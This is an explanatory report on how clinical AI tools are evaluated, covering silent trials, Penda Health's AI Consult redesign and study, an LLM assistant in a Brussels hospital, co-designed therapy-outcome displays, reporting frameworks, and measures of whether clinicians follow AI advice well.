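A model can perform much worse on live data than on stored data. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to estimate each child's chance of needing surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on stored images. On the first 523 live kidney scans, from 150 children, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. It flagged every kidney as needing surgery, but no doctor saw the flags.

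### How a silent trial runs

Developers first freeze the model, so that everyone knows which version they are testing, and connect it to the service's live records. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe software that does this for models that read pathology slides, and they have used it at three institutions. The software searches the laboratory's system for new cases at set intervals, looking back far enough to catch late entries. It gives each combination of slide and model version its own key, so that overlapping searches don't process the same slide twice. The log holds the time, score, model version and any error. Failed runs belong in the results, because in clinical use the clinician would have got no answer.

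The researchers then have to keep the output away from the people treating the patients. In Toronto, a separate team recorded the predictions while the clinical team worked as usual. This separation is harder in a small service where the person running the study also sees patients.

Next the researchers wait for outcomes and link them to the logged predictions. If the outcome that matters takes years, *AI as an intervention* suggests using an earlier one that tends to go with it. For a therapy tool, this could be the client's score at the end of treatment instead of relapse two years later. A silent trial is also the best chance to measure a tool's accuracy, because clinicians aren't yet acting on its flags. After launch, a patient who recovers because of a flag looks like a false alarm, so a tool that works well can seem to get less accurate.

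Finally, the researchers compare the results with thresholds they set before the trial began. Kwong and colleagues aimed for 90% sensitivity because their clinical experts thought missed cases would be particularly harmful. Without a threshold, almost any result can look acceptable. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, ran a model silently for six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where it predicted whether each of 1,052 admissions would be short or long. It was right for 88% of patients in stored data and 78% in live use. They called the live results consistent with the earlier ones, which overstates the agreement. Judging by their figures, short stays, which the model predicted less accurately, rose from about 31% of patients to about 39%, but that change alone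 would have lowered accuracy by only about one point.

The protocol should also state what happens if the tool misses a threshold. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* gives some options for a gap in accuracy between groups of patients: change the model, restrict its use, monitor it more closely or don't deploy it.

### What live data reveal

Kwong and colleagues traced the model's poor performance in the silent trial to the file format. The stored images were JPEGs and the live ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, since the children in the silent trial were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Because they had used these patients to find the fix, they retrained the model and ran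 a second silent trial on 711 new scans, where the AUC was 0.91. Sensitivity was 97% and specificity 54%, so the cut-off they had set to catch 90% of cases caught more than planned, probably with extra false alarms.

Missing and late entries usually do less damage, but they are harder to notice. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that ran silently for a year at the University of Michigan's hospital, estimating each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.778 on the previous year's stored data and 0.767 on 26,864 live hospital stays, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

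The study's method of tracing the difference is useful for any tool. After the year ended, the researchers extracted the same patients' data again from the research database, which by then held the late entries and corrections, and got an AUC of 0.783. The patients had therefore not become harder to rank. The estimated loss of 0.016 came from the live data feed, although this loss too could have been due to chance. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two sources at least once. Medication history mattered most. In the first half of the study, replacing its live version with the stored one raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787. The feed also failed completely on 10 of 356 days.

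The predicted probabilities also got worse, but mostly because of changes between the two years. About 1% of the inputs, mainly drugs and ward locations, had become noticeably more or less common. That can happen when staff change what they prescribe, where they put patients or how they record either. A team can repair a bad feed, but changes like these call for recalibrating the model, possibly more than once.

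A timestamped log also gives the number of alerts per shift, which depends on the counting rules. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, the researchers silenced a sepsis tool for six hours after each alarm. Without such a rule, a single patient could set off alarms all night. The timing of alerts matters too. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), intensive-care doctors at the University Hospital of Bern complained that a tool for predicting organ failure often raised alarms just after a patient was admitted, when they were already at the bedside. A silent trial could have revealed this pattern before the tool went into use.

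Staff in a silent trial don't know what the tool predicted, so it can't influence when they notice a problem. This allows a fairer test of whether the tool detects problems before they do. Yang and colleagues propose that independent assessors estimate when each patient's condition changed. Researchers would then report how often the tool raised its first alarm before staff recognised the problem, and by how long.

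Accuracy at one site is a poor guide to accuracy at another. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran a model in real time on 77,973 patients. Its performance varied between clinical settings, so they recommend recalibrating it before use in a new one. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* compared two models with the existing screening in one community. For suicide attempts within 30 days, the weaker model had an AUC of 0.69, the stronger model 0.84 and the screening 0.71. At the cut-off that found 35% of the people who attempted suicide within 90 days, staff would have needed to assess 172 people per attempt with the weaker model, 50 with the stronger one and 39 with the screening. The last two figures are too uncertain to tell apart, but a service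 that adopted the weaker model would probably have been worse off than with its existing screening.

Checking a model's performance in separate groups of patients requires enough cases in each group. In the second silent trial in Toronto, the repaired model caught every obstructed kidney among girls, but there were only six such scans. A model that misses a quarter of such cases on average would still catch all six about 18% of the time.

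### The case for local evaluation

Researchers have published few silent trials, and these vary a lot. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria. According to Campanella and colleagues, these came from 16 countries. Nearly all the papers reported technical measures such as the AUC and positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the tool's output against what was clinically true of the patients at that site, and those checks varied in thoroughness. The papers reported less about consulting staff and patients, or about how people would work with the tool. A hospital therefore learns little from a supplier's statement that a tool has "passed a silent trial" unless it knows what the trial measured.

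Several of these researchers belong to CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group led by Melissa McCradden, an ethicist of medical AI at Adelaide University. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that the main thing hospitals lack is local evidence of performance, fairness and safety. They would also use silent trials to choose risk thresholds, check data security and involve patients. In the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent stage an "algorithm graveyard" and considers this a good thing, because hospitals can then concentrate on tools that work in the real setting.

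McCradden would like silent trials to be mandatory before AI tools are adopted in medicine, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), though people disagree about which stages of testing should be compulsory. No formal guidelines exist yet. CANAIRI expects to finish its own in mid-2027, according to Adelaide University's *Bridging Healthcare Gaps with AI*, which is paid content. The group now prefers "translational trial", partly because "silent" sounds secretive and partly because the group wants the trials to cover legal, environmental and human factors as well as accuracy.

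The argument for local testing is strong. No study at another hospital would have found the file-format problem in Toronto, for example. The case for making local testing compulsory is less clear. Kwong and colleagues say that a silent trial needs enough patients, AI expertise, data storage and a senior clinician to champion it. A small therapy service may have none of these. If every service had to run one, some would probably run trials too small to detect anything. Shared software such as STEP reduces the work, but each site still has to build and check its own data connections.

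### What hiding the output leaves untested

Nobody sees the output in a silent trial, so the trial can't show whether clinicians would open it, trust it or treat patients differently because of it. Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 families, and 68% supported using AI in their care, but people's views on a tool they haven't used are weak evidence of what they will do with it.

Hiding the output can also conceal practical problems. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya, built a silent mode into AI Consult, an LLM-based tool that alerts clinicians to possible errors during a visit. This mode logged alerts without showing them to clinicians. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), people watching clinicians at work found that slow systems were delaying the feedback, a problem that testing before launch had missed. Penda kept the silent mode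 running after launch for clinicians who didn't have the tool, so researchers could compare visits where an alert appeared with visits where one would have appeared.

A harder problem arises when the tool detects something dangerous that the treating clinician has missed. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the researchers ran software silently in the NHS, anonymised the data and reviewed the output only afterwards. This protected patients from untested advice, but it meant that nobody could act on any cancer that the software had found and the radiologist had missed. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a service that handled such cases differently, though it wasn't a silent trial. When the software disagreed with the radiologist's report, a radiologist employed by the supplier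 reviewed the X-ray. Findings that could affect a patient's care then went back to the hospital, where another radiologist checked them.

Acting on every flag would turn a silent trial into an uncontrolled launch of an unproven tool, but ignoring an obvious danger that a researcher has seen is hard to defend. A reasonable compromise is to act on facts in the record that would alarm any clinician, but not on the tool's unvalidated predictions. The protocol has to specify who checks, how quickly, and whom they call. It also has to specify how to analyze those patients' data, since the call may change their outcomes.

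### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol is invented. It tests a tool that flags therapy clients who are unlikely to improve. The service has 20 practitioners and takes on 250 clients a month. The tool makes one prediction per client, after the third questionnaire. Improvement means a reliable fall in PHQ-9 or GAD-7 score by the end of treatment.

| Measure | Pass mark (invented) |
|---|---|
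| Coverage | At least 95% of clients with three questionnaires get a score within 24 hours |
| Sensitivity | The tool flags at least 224 of 320 clients who don't improve (70%) |
| Correct flags | At least 60% of flagged clients don't improve |
| New information | At least 64 correct flags concern clients whose practitioner expected them to improve |
| Workload | No more than two new flags per practitioner per week, on average |
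| Groups | Sensitivity in any group is no more than 15 points below that for other clients |

If 20% of clients leave before the third questionnaire and 40% of the rest don't improve, the service needs 1,000 clients to get 800 predictions and 320 clients who don't improve. With 320 such clients, an observed sensitivity of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 75%. Recruitment takes four months, and the last clients need up to four more months to finish treatment, so the trial lasts about eight months. If more clients improve than expected, the service keeps recruiting until it has 320 who didn't improve.

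The tool could pass on sensitivity by flagging everyone, but then only 40% of its flags would be correct. Practitioners record their own forecasts at the third questionnaire to test whether the tool adds to what they already know. Being asked may make them more attentive, which would make the tool's contribution look smaller. The group comparison covers sex, age band, ethnicity and first language. In a group with only 60 clients who don't improve, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the comparison can detect only large gaps. Smaller groups count as untested.

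The researchers do one early check of the results, after the first 80 clients who don't improve. They stop the trial if the tool has flagged fewer than 45 of them, which would happen less than one time in 100 if its true sensitivity were 70%. They don't stop early for good results, because that would leave too few clients to test the tool in each group. If late scores push coverage below 80% for two weeks in a row, they pause the trial, repair the feed and restart the count. They also restart the count after any change to the model.

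For safety, a clinician outside the treating team checks each week for clients who have reported thoughts of self-harm on the PHQ-9 but have no recorded response, and phones the duty practitioner the same day about any they find. The check doesn't use the tool's flags, and the researchers report results both with and without these clients.

If the tool just met the pass marks, it would raise about 373 flags to find 224 clients. If reviewing each flag took 15 minutes at £40 an hour, and the software and data connection cost £12,000, the total would be about £15,700, or £70 per correct flag. The review time is a guess until practitioners start reviewing flags.

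## Fitting the tool into clinical work

A tool that passed its silent trial can still fail once clinicians start using it. Whether it helps depends on who receives the output, when and on which screen, how much extra work it creates, and whether that person has the time and authority to respond. An accurate sepsis alert does little good if it goes to a nurse who can't prescribe antibiotics and has to find a doctor. If it goes to a doctor's inbox, the doctor may not open it until the end of the shift.

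A tool's content also has to suit the decision it supports. *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings* (Owoyemi, Osuchukwu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a diabetes tool at a Utah hospital that lacked some of the information clinicians and patients wanted when choosing a treatment. The paper's checklist for teams planning such tools has 35 questions, which a panel of health professionals helped refine.

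### How Penda Health redesigned AI Consult

Penda Health has 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Penda had already built decision trees into its electronic records. Together with other quality-improvement work, they raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered only some common conditions.

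With the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, clinicians requested feedback from an LLM during a visit by clicking a button in the patient's record and choosing what they wanted feedback on. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases. They rated 85 replies as good or outstanding and 14 as neutral, could not assess one case, and found nothing unsafe. But the sample was small, and if 3% of replies had been unsafe, a check of 99 cases would still have had a 5% chance of finding none.

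Clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. Clinicians also press a button for advice when they are unsure, so improving the advice won't help those who are confidently wrong and see no reason to ask.

Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run automatically, starting in January 2025. Each time the clinician moves on from a main field of the record, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far to the LLM. The LLM returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow appears as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can then leave the decision unchanged.

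Most of the later changes concerned timing and the number of interruptions. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If the alert had come an hour later, someone would have had to trace the family.

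In early tests, the tool raised too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history. The details were reasonable to ask for, but recording all of them would have changed the clinicians' work more than Penda thought practical. Penda relaxed the threshold for these alerts and kept red alerts for missing vital signs. Another fault was that acknowledging a red alert started a new check on whatever the clinician was still typing, which could set off another alert. Penda added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was coming. It also chose a fast model, GPT-4o, over slower reasoning models. After staff found the tool running slowly in the clinics, engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

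These changes were not enough to make clinicians act on the alerts. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. In the first month the rate was only slightly lower for clinicians with the tool than for those without it, for whom the software ran silently. Penda then started a coaching campaign. Respected colleagues in each clinic helped the others, training sessions went through real cases where a red alert had improved care, and clinicians received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among peers. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so coaches asked them to write during the visit. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed around 40% in the other group. The tenth of clinicians with the highest rates improved at first and then slipped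 back.

A clinician could lower this rate by writing notes that satisfy the software, so the rate needs an outside check. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colours are therefore informative, but green is weak reassurance when about a third of those visits had a treatment error.

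### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Penda and OpenAI studied the redesigned tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 clinics. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups, 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. They scored four areas of care from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main analysis starts on 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

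| Area | Fewer errors, first month (95% interval) | Fewer errors, from 1 March (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided, from 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Investigations | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

These are relative reductions. If a 16% reduction avoids one diagnostic error per 18 visits, that implies an error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. The same calculation for treatment errors gives about 57% without the tool and 49% with it. Rates this high by the raters' standard mean that either care was often poor or the raters were strict, and probably some of both.

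The biggest doubt is that the raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A clinician who had always asked about earlier illnesses but only now wrote down the answers would seem to make fewer errors. This could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, but it's a less convincing explanation for treatment, where the raters also found fewer wrong medicines.

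Two physicians rating the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Such disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. Clinicians with and without the tool worked side by side, and one said that better notes had spread to colleagues who didn't have it, which would also shrink the difference. The group with the tool had a larger share of its visits in one of Penda's three regions (43% against 34%), but adjusting for clinic and patient characteristics barely changed the results for diagnosis and treatment.

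The larger effect after 1 March is harder to interpret. The researchers credit the coaching, but by then clinicians had also used the tool for a month, and Penda had fixed its speed problems and adjusted its thresholds. The 13% is best read as the combined effect of the tool and an energetic campaign to get people to use it. A service that bought only the software might get something closer to the first month's 4%.

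The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If visit length alone limited the number of patients, a clinician would see about 29 in an eight-hour shift instead of 37. The extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks, where clinicians went back and changed their records, so some of it was probably useful.

When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain that difference, and only about 39% of patients answered, so the study does not establish whether patients benefited. A randomised trial of nearly 10,000 visits later tested this. Staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, and the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of them. One concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died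 during the first month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but the alerts did not appear reliably on the screen at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

Of the paper's 18 authors, ten came from Penda, which developed the tool, seven from OpenAI, whose model it used, and one from Nairobi County. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. The researchers published their analysis code but not the patient data, so outsiders can check the method but can't repeat the analysis. The random assignment and blinded ratings make the result hard to dismiss, but the people who designed and reported the study had an interest in its success.

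### A hospital assistant that waits for questions

Penda gave up on a button, but a tool that waits for a request can work well when people know what they are looking for. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an LLM assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. Doctors had said in workshops that they mainly wanted easier access to information. The assistant looks like an ordinary chatbot and opens inside the patient's record only when someone calls it up. It reads the patient's medicines, allergies and up to 20 documents, then answers with links to its sources. Doctors know when they want last year's scan result, so there is little need to interrupt them.

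In a one-month pilot with 28 senior doctors from nine specialties, 18 used the assistant every day and 5 stopped after trying it. In the first week the launch icon was missing for some patients, and the assistant sometimes failed to fetch documents. The doctors rated only 47 of 815 replies, 25 positively and 22 negatively. The most common reason for a negative rating was missing information. One such complaint led the team to pathology results that the system had not indexed correctly.

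The hospital then opened the assistant to all doctors, nurses and students. Over about five months, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and 55% of them used it at least once a week. The paper reports a median of one conversation per person per day, but the totals average about 15 per person over the whole period, so the median presumably counts only days when a person used the assistant. About 63% of conversations were requests to find or summarise information, and 11% were about clinical decisions.

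Users rated only 190 replies, less than 1% of the total and down from about 6% in the pilot, so a hospital can't rely on users to volunteer error reports once a tool becomes routine. Griot and colleagues suggest checking random samples of conversations instead. Their conclusion that the assistant delivers consistent value goes further than their data, because they chose not to measure time saved or patient outcomes, and frequent use shows only that many people thought it worth opening.

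### Designing a display with therapists

The tool that Hisler and colleagues tested in Berkshire predicts whether an online-therapy client will improve. Its model already worked on stored data when the developers had to decide how to show a practitioner a discouraging prediction. Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health*, worked on this with practitioners, an approach known as co-design. The researchers came from Microsoft, Trinity College Dublin and SilverCloud, which sells the therapy programme.

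They first interviewed 15 practitioners about their work. A review takes 10 to 15 minutes per patient. Practitioners look at the symptom scores early on, spend little more time on them if the scores are improving, and look for reasons if they are not. When a patient isn't improving, the decision to change treatment usually goes through a supervision meeting. A case typically comes up there about four weeks into treatment. A prediction based on three questionnaires is available at about that point, so it can inform the decision.

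The researchers then showed mock-ups of the display to 13 practitioners, seven of whom they had already interviewed. The designs included a dial with green and red zones and a percentage, a table of predicted outcomes in words, a comparison with similar patients, and a percentage beside each patient on the practitioner's list. The practitioners preferred the plainest design, a small bar with an arrow and a short phrase. One compared the red "NO" on the dial to a warning light in a car. Words alone seemed vague, but percentages could lead people to worry about the difference between 95% and 98%.

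Most of the practitioners worried that repeated bad predictions would make them doubt their own competence. One said she might stop looking for the cause and wait for the supervision meeting instead. With a list of predictions for all patients, practitioners would see the bad ones at every login, and the comparison with similar patients might make colleagues compete. Some supervisors, however, liked the idea of using the predictions to monitor staff. Practitioners also feared that colleagues short of time would accept the prediction without thinking, or give less support to patients predicted to recover.

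The cut-off made this harder. Thieme and colleagues set it so that the model would rarely predict improvement for someone who wouldn't improve, because that patient might miss out on extra help. As a result, the model recognised only 66% of the patients whose depression did improve. If 50 of 100 patients improve, the model predicts improvement for 33 of them and for two or three of the others. About 64 patients get a discouraging prediction, which is wrong for 17 of them. Practitioners thought these errors mattered less, since they would try harder with those patients. But they had also said that frequent bad predictions might demoralise them, and they couldn't know from mock-ups which reaction they would have.

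Most participants were experienced and all worked for the same NHS trust, so newer staff might react differently. One participant complained that a prediction would not tell her what to do next. Her complaint is consistent with trials of older feedback systems, in which support tools seemed to add more than the warning did.

### Early live evaluation with few users

In an early live evaluation, perhaps five to twenty clinicians use the tool's real output with real patients while researchers watch closely to find and fix problems of fit before a large trial. A group this small is enough to find common problems. If a problem affects 30% of users, the chance that at least one of six users runs into it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. If it affects 5% of users, the chance is only 26%, so a smooth evaluation doesn't rule out rarer problems.

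Observation means sitting in the clinic and noting what the clinician is doing when the output appears and what happens next. A log can record that someone closed an alert after two seconds, but not that the patient was crying at the time. Logs are still useful for counts, such as how often clinicians override the tool, which is one rough measure of how much they rely on it.

Time per task should include the time spent checking and correcting the output. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports on 100 physicians at a large hospital who could start each reply from an LLM's draft or a blank page. They used the draft for 58% of replies. Replies that kept a good part of it took 153 seconds and blank-page replies took 157, a difference that chance could explain. Because the physicians chose when to use the draft, even a large saving might only have meant that they used it for easier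 messages. Staff are also slower while they learn the tool, so researchers should time the task again after staff have adapted. Digital Health Canada lists the time staff need to adapt as a separate measure.

Researchers should record errors in the output separately from errors in how people read it. Some practitioners in the SilverCloud sessions could have thought the dial ran from getting worse to getting better, when its left end meant only that a reliable improvement was unlikely. Accuracy tests won't reveal this kind of misreading, which can happen even when every prediction is correct.

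In interviews, asking people about the last alert they received works better than asking whether they like the tool. All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered Penda's survey said it improved their care, but 21 others did not answer. A free-text comment was more useful to the designers: one clinician complained that the tool raised red alerts about injections even when the clinician had written that the patient was vomiting everything.

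The team should keep the tool fixed during each round and change it between rounds. Each round should also include some new users, because the earlier ones have learned to work around the tool's faults. In an invented example, six practitioners receive 30 flags in each round about clients who are unlikely to improve.

| Invented example | Where the flag appears | Flags opened | Median extra time per opened flag |
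|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Weekly email | 9 of 30 | 6 minutes |
| Round 2 | The client's review page | 25 of 30 | 9 minutes |
| Round 3 | The review page, with recent scores beside it | 26 of 30 | 4 minutes |

Moving the flag out of the email almost certainly helped. The shorter time in round 3 could be due to the scores or to practice, and comparing new users with experienced ones would help separate the two. If none of the 30 flags in a round led to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 10%, so a supervisor should review every case in which a practitioner changed treatment because of a flag. Once the design settles, the team freezes it so that the later trial tests the same tool the service would use.

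### Reporting guidelines and implementation frameworks

Small studies like these are easy to report badly, for example by leaving out how many clinicians stopped using the tool. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out a checklist called DECIDE-AI, with 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it concentrates on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors (how people work with the tool) and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, calls for researchers to state current practice, the intended patients and users, where the tool will sit in the care pathway and what effect it should have on patients. A team that can't state these things probably isn't ready to test the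 tool on people.

*New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released* notes that the experts left users' trust out of the checklist because there is no accepted way to measure it. They were also divided about changing a tool during its evaluation, since this can improve the design but makes the results harder to interpret.

Other researchers have used DECIDE-AI to appraise published work. In *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, reviewers searched 5,987 records, found six eligible studies and counted how many of the AI-specific items each one addressed. They treated these counts as an assessment of quality, but a thorough report on a tool that fits poorly into clinical work would score well.

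DECIDE-AI covers a single early study, but a tool can do well in that study and still be abandoned two years later. Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published the NASSS framework (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) in 2017 to explain such failures. Its users rate a project as simple, complicated or complex in seven areas: the illness, the technology, its value to developers and patients, the people who must adopt it, the organisation, the wider system of regulation and funding, and how all of these change over time. Greenhalgh and colleagues applied it to six programmes, including video consultations and remote monitoring of heart failure, and found that those complex in several areas rarely, if ever, became routine.

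The framework reveals obstacles that a study of users would miss. Doctors at Saint-Luc readily adopted the assistant, but the hospital had bought a $400,000 server, which other projects also use. It had also registered the software with the Belgian medicines agency as an in-house medical device, assessed the data-protection risks and connected the assistant to a regional network of patient documents. Griot and colleagues think a smaller model on hardware costing less than $50,000 would be enough for many tasks, but another hospital would still have to do the legal and technical work.

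*AI for IMPACTS Framework* (Jacob, 2025) draws on 44 studies for a similar list specific to AI. Its 28 criteria fall into seven groups: workflow, monitoring, performance, acceptability and training, cost, technical safety, and the ability to spread to other sites. Jacob has yet to validate the list with an expert panel or test it in a health service. A small service will probably learn more from watching clinicians use the tool for a few mornings than from working through 28 criteria. The longer lists are more useful when a service wants to extend a tool from one clinic to many with different staffing, record systems and budgets.

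## Whether clinicians use the feedback and decide better

Once a tool fits into the working day, a service still has to find out whether clinicians make better decisions with it than without it. Developers often report something easier to measure, such as how many clinicians like the tool or how many of its recommendations they accept.

### Four measures of use

Stated acceptability is what clinicians say about a tool in a survey or interview. The opening rate is the share of outputs they look at, which the software can log. Adherence is the share of recommendations they follow. A tool can score well on all three and still make care worse. The measure closest to patients' benefit compares how often clinicians follow the advice when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong.

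Adherence alone can't separate good use from bad. Penda's left-in-red rate, for example, falls whenever a clinician satisfies a red alert, even if the alert was mistaken. A two-by-two table keeps the cases apart:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The decision improves | The clinician misses a chance to improve it (under-reliance) |
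| Advice is wrong | The decision gets worse (over-reliance) | The clinician avoids an error |

The table covers only patients for whom the clinician's own decision would have differed from the tool's recommendation. When the two match, the advice may be logged as followed even though it changed nothing. A tool that usually recommends what clinicians had already decided can therefore have very high recorded adherence.

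In a hypothetical example, a tool disagrees with clinicians' first decisions about 100 of 1,000 patients. The tool is right about 40 of the 100, and the clinicians are right about 60. They agree on the other 900 patients and are right about 850 of them. Clinicians alone would therefore get 910 decisions right, and the tool alone would get 890. Clinic A follows the tool in 90% of the disagreements, whether its advice is good or bad. Clinic B follows it in only 40% but is better at choosing when to follow it.

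| Invented example | A follows | A doesn't follow | B follows | B doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right (40) | 36 | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| Tool wrong (60) | 54 | 6 | 10 | 50 |

Clinic A gets 42 of the 100 disagreements right, for a total of 892 correct decisions, 18 fewer than it would have made without the tool. Clinic B gets 80 right, for a total of 930, which is more than the clinicians or the tool would get right alone. Judging the clinics by adherence would wrongly favor Clinic A.

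If clinicians can't tell good advice from bad, following more of it helps only when the tool is right in more than half of its disagreements with them, assuming all errors do equal harm. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. The tool in the example is right about 89% of patients but wrong in 60% of its disagreements with clinicians. To fill in such a table, researchers need to know what each clinician had decided before seeing the advice and have a way to judge who was right that doesn't depend on the tool.

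### Paired care plans in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, collected both. They worked with 21 community health extension workers in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma and may be the main clinician a patient sees in understaffed public clinics.

The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. A health worker first saw the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment. Software sent the plan to an LLM and prompted it to give brief advice, as a supervising doctor would, recommending only tests and drugs the clinic had. The worker then wrote a second plan, adopting only the advice they agreed with.

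A physician at the clinic saw the patient separately, made their own plan and treated the patient, so neither of the worker's plans affected care. Research staff then offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them. Finally, the physician rated the worker's two plans without knowing which one the worker had written after the LLM's feedback.

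In 95% of visits, the health workers said the tool helped them give better care, and all 19 who answered the final survey wanted to keep using it. They reported an LLM error in 0.5% of visits, but 10 of 18 said at the end that the advice sometimes contained errors. Reporting an error during a visit meant writing an explanation, which probably discouraged reporting. After reading the advice, the health workers changed the tests for 33% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the prescriptions for 54%.

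The on-site physicians saw little improvement:

| On-site physicians' judgment | Before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains any error | 64% | −0.9 points |
| Missing diagnosis | 43% | 0.0 points |
| Missing medicine | 38% | −2.5 points |
| Missing care instructions | 41% | −2.2 points |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 21% | +0.4 points |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 |

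Only the changes in missing medicines, missing instructions and unhelpful tests are larger than chance would easily explain, and the change in unhelpful tests is for the worse. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of plans with any error runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of 2, so a large improvement is unlikely by this measure. The share of plans that the physicians thought could do severe harm fell by about 1 percentage point from 3%. This result is borderline, but it would matter if confirmed, because a tool that prevents a few serious mistakes may be worth having even if most plans stay the same.

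The feedback had mixed effects on laboratory testing. The workers ordered 30 fewer malaria tests, and only one of the tests they dropped would have been positive. In that case, the LLM had advised the worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before treating, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The workers also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and each group found one more case. The share of patients whose treatment for the three conditions was wrong or missing fell only slightly, from 7.4% to about 7.0%.

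### Which advice the workers followed

The LLM recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-5, to sort these by whether they would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have done so, 35% would have moved the plan further away, and the rest were unclear. The workers followed 34% of the recommendations. Of those, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, only slightly more than the 53% expected if the workers had chosen at random.

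Dividing the number followed by the number made, separately for each kind of advice, gives a more detailed picture:

| Part of the plan | Followed when it moved the plan closer | Followed when it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

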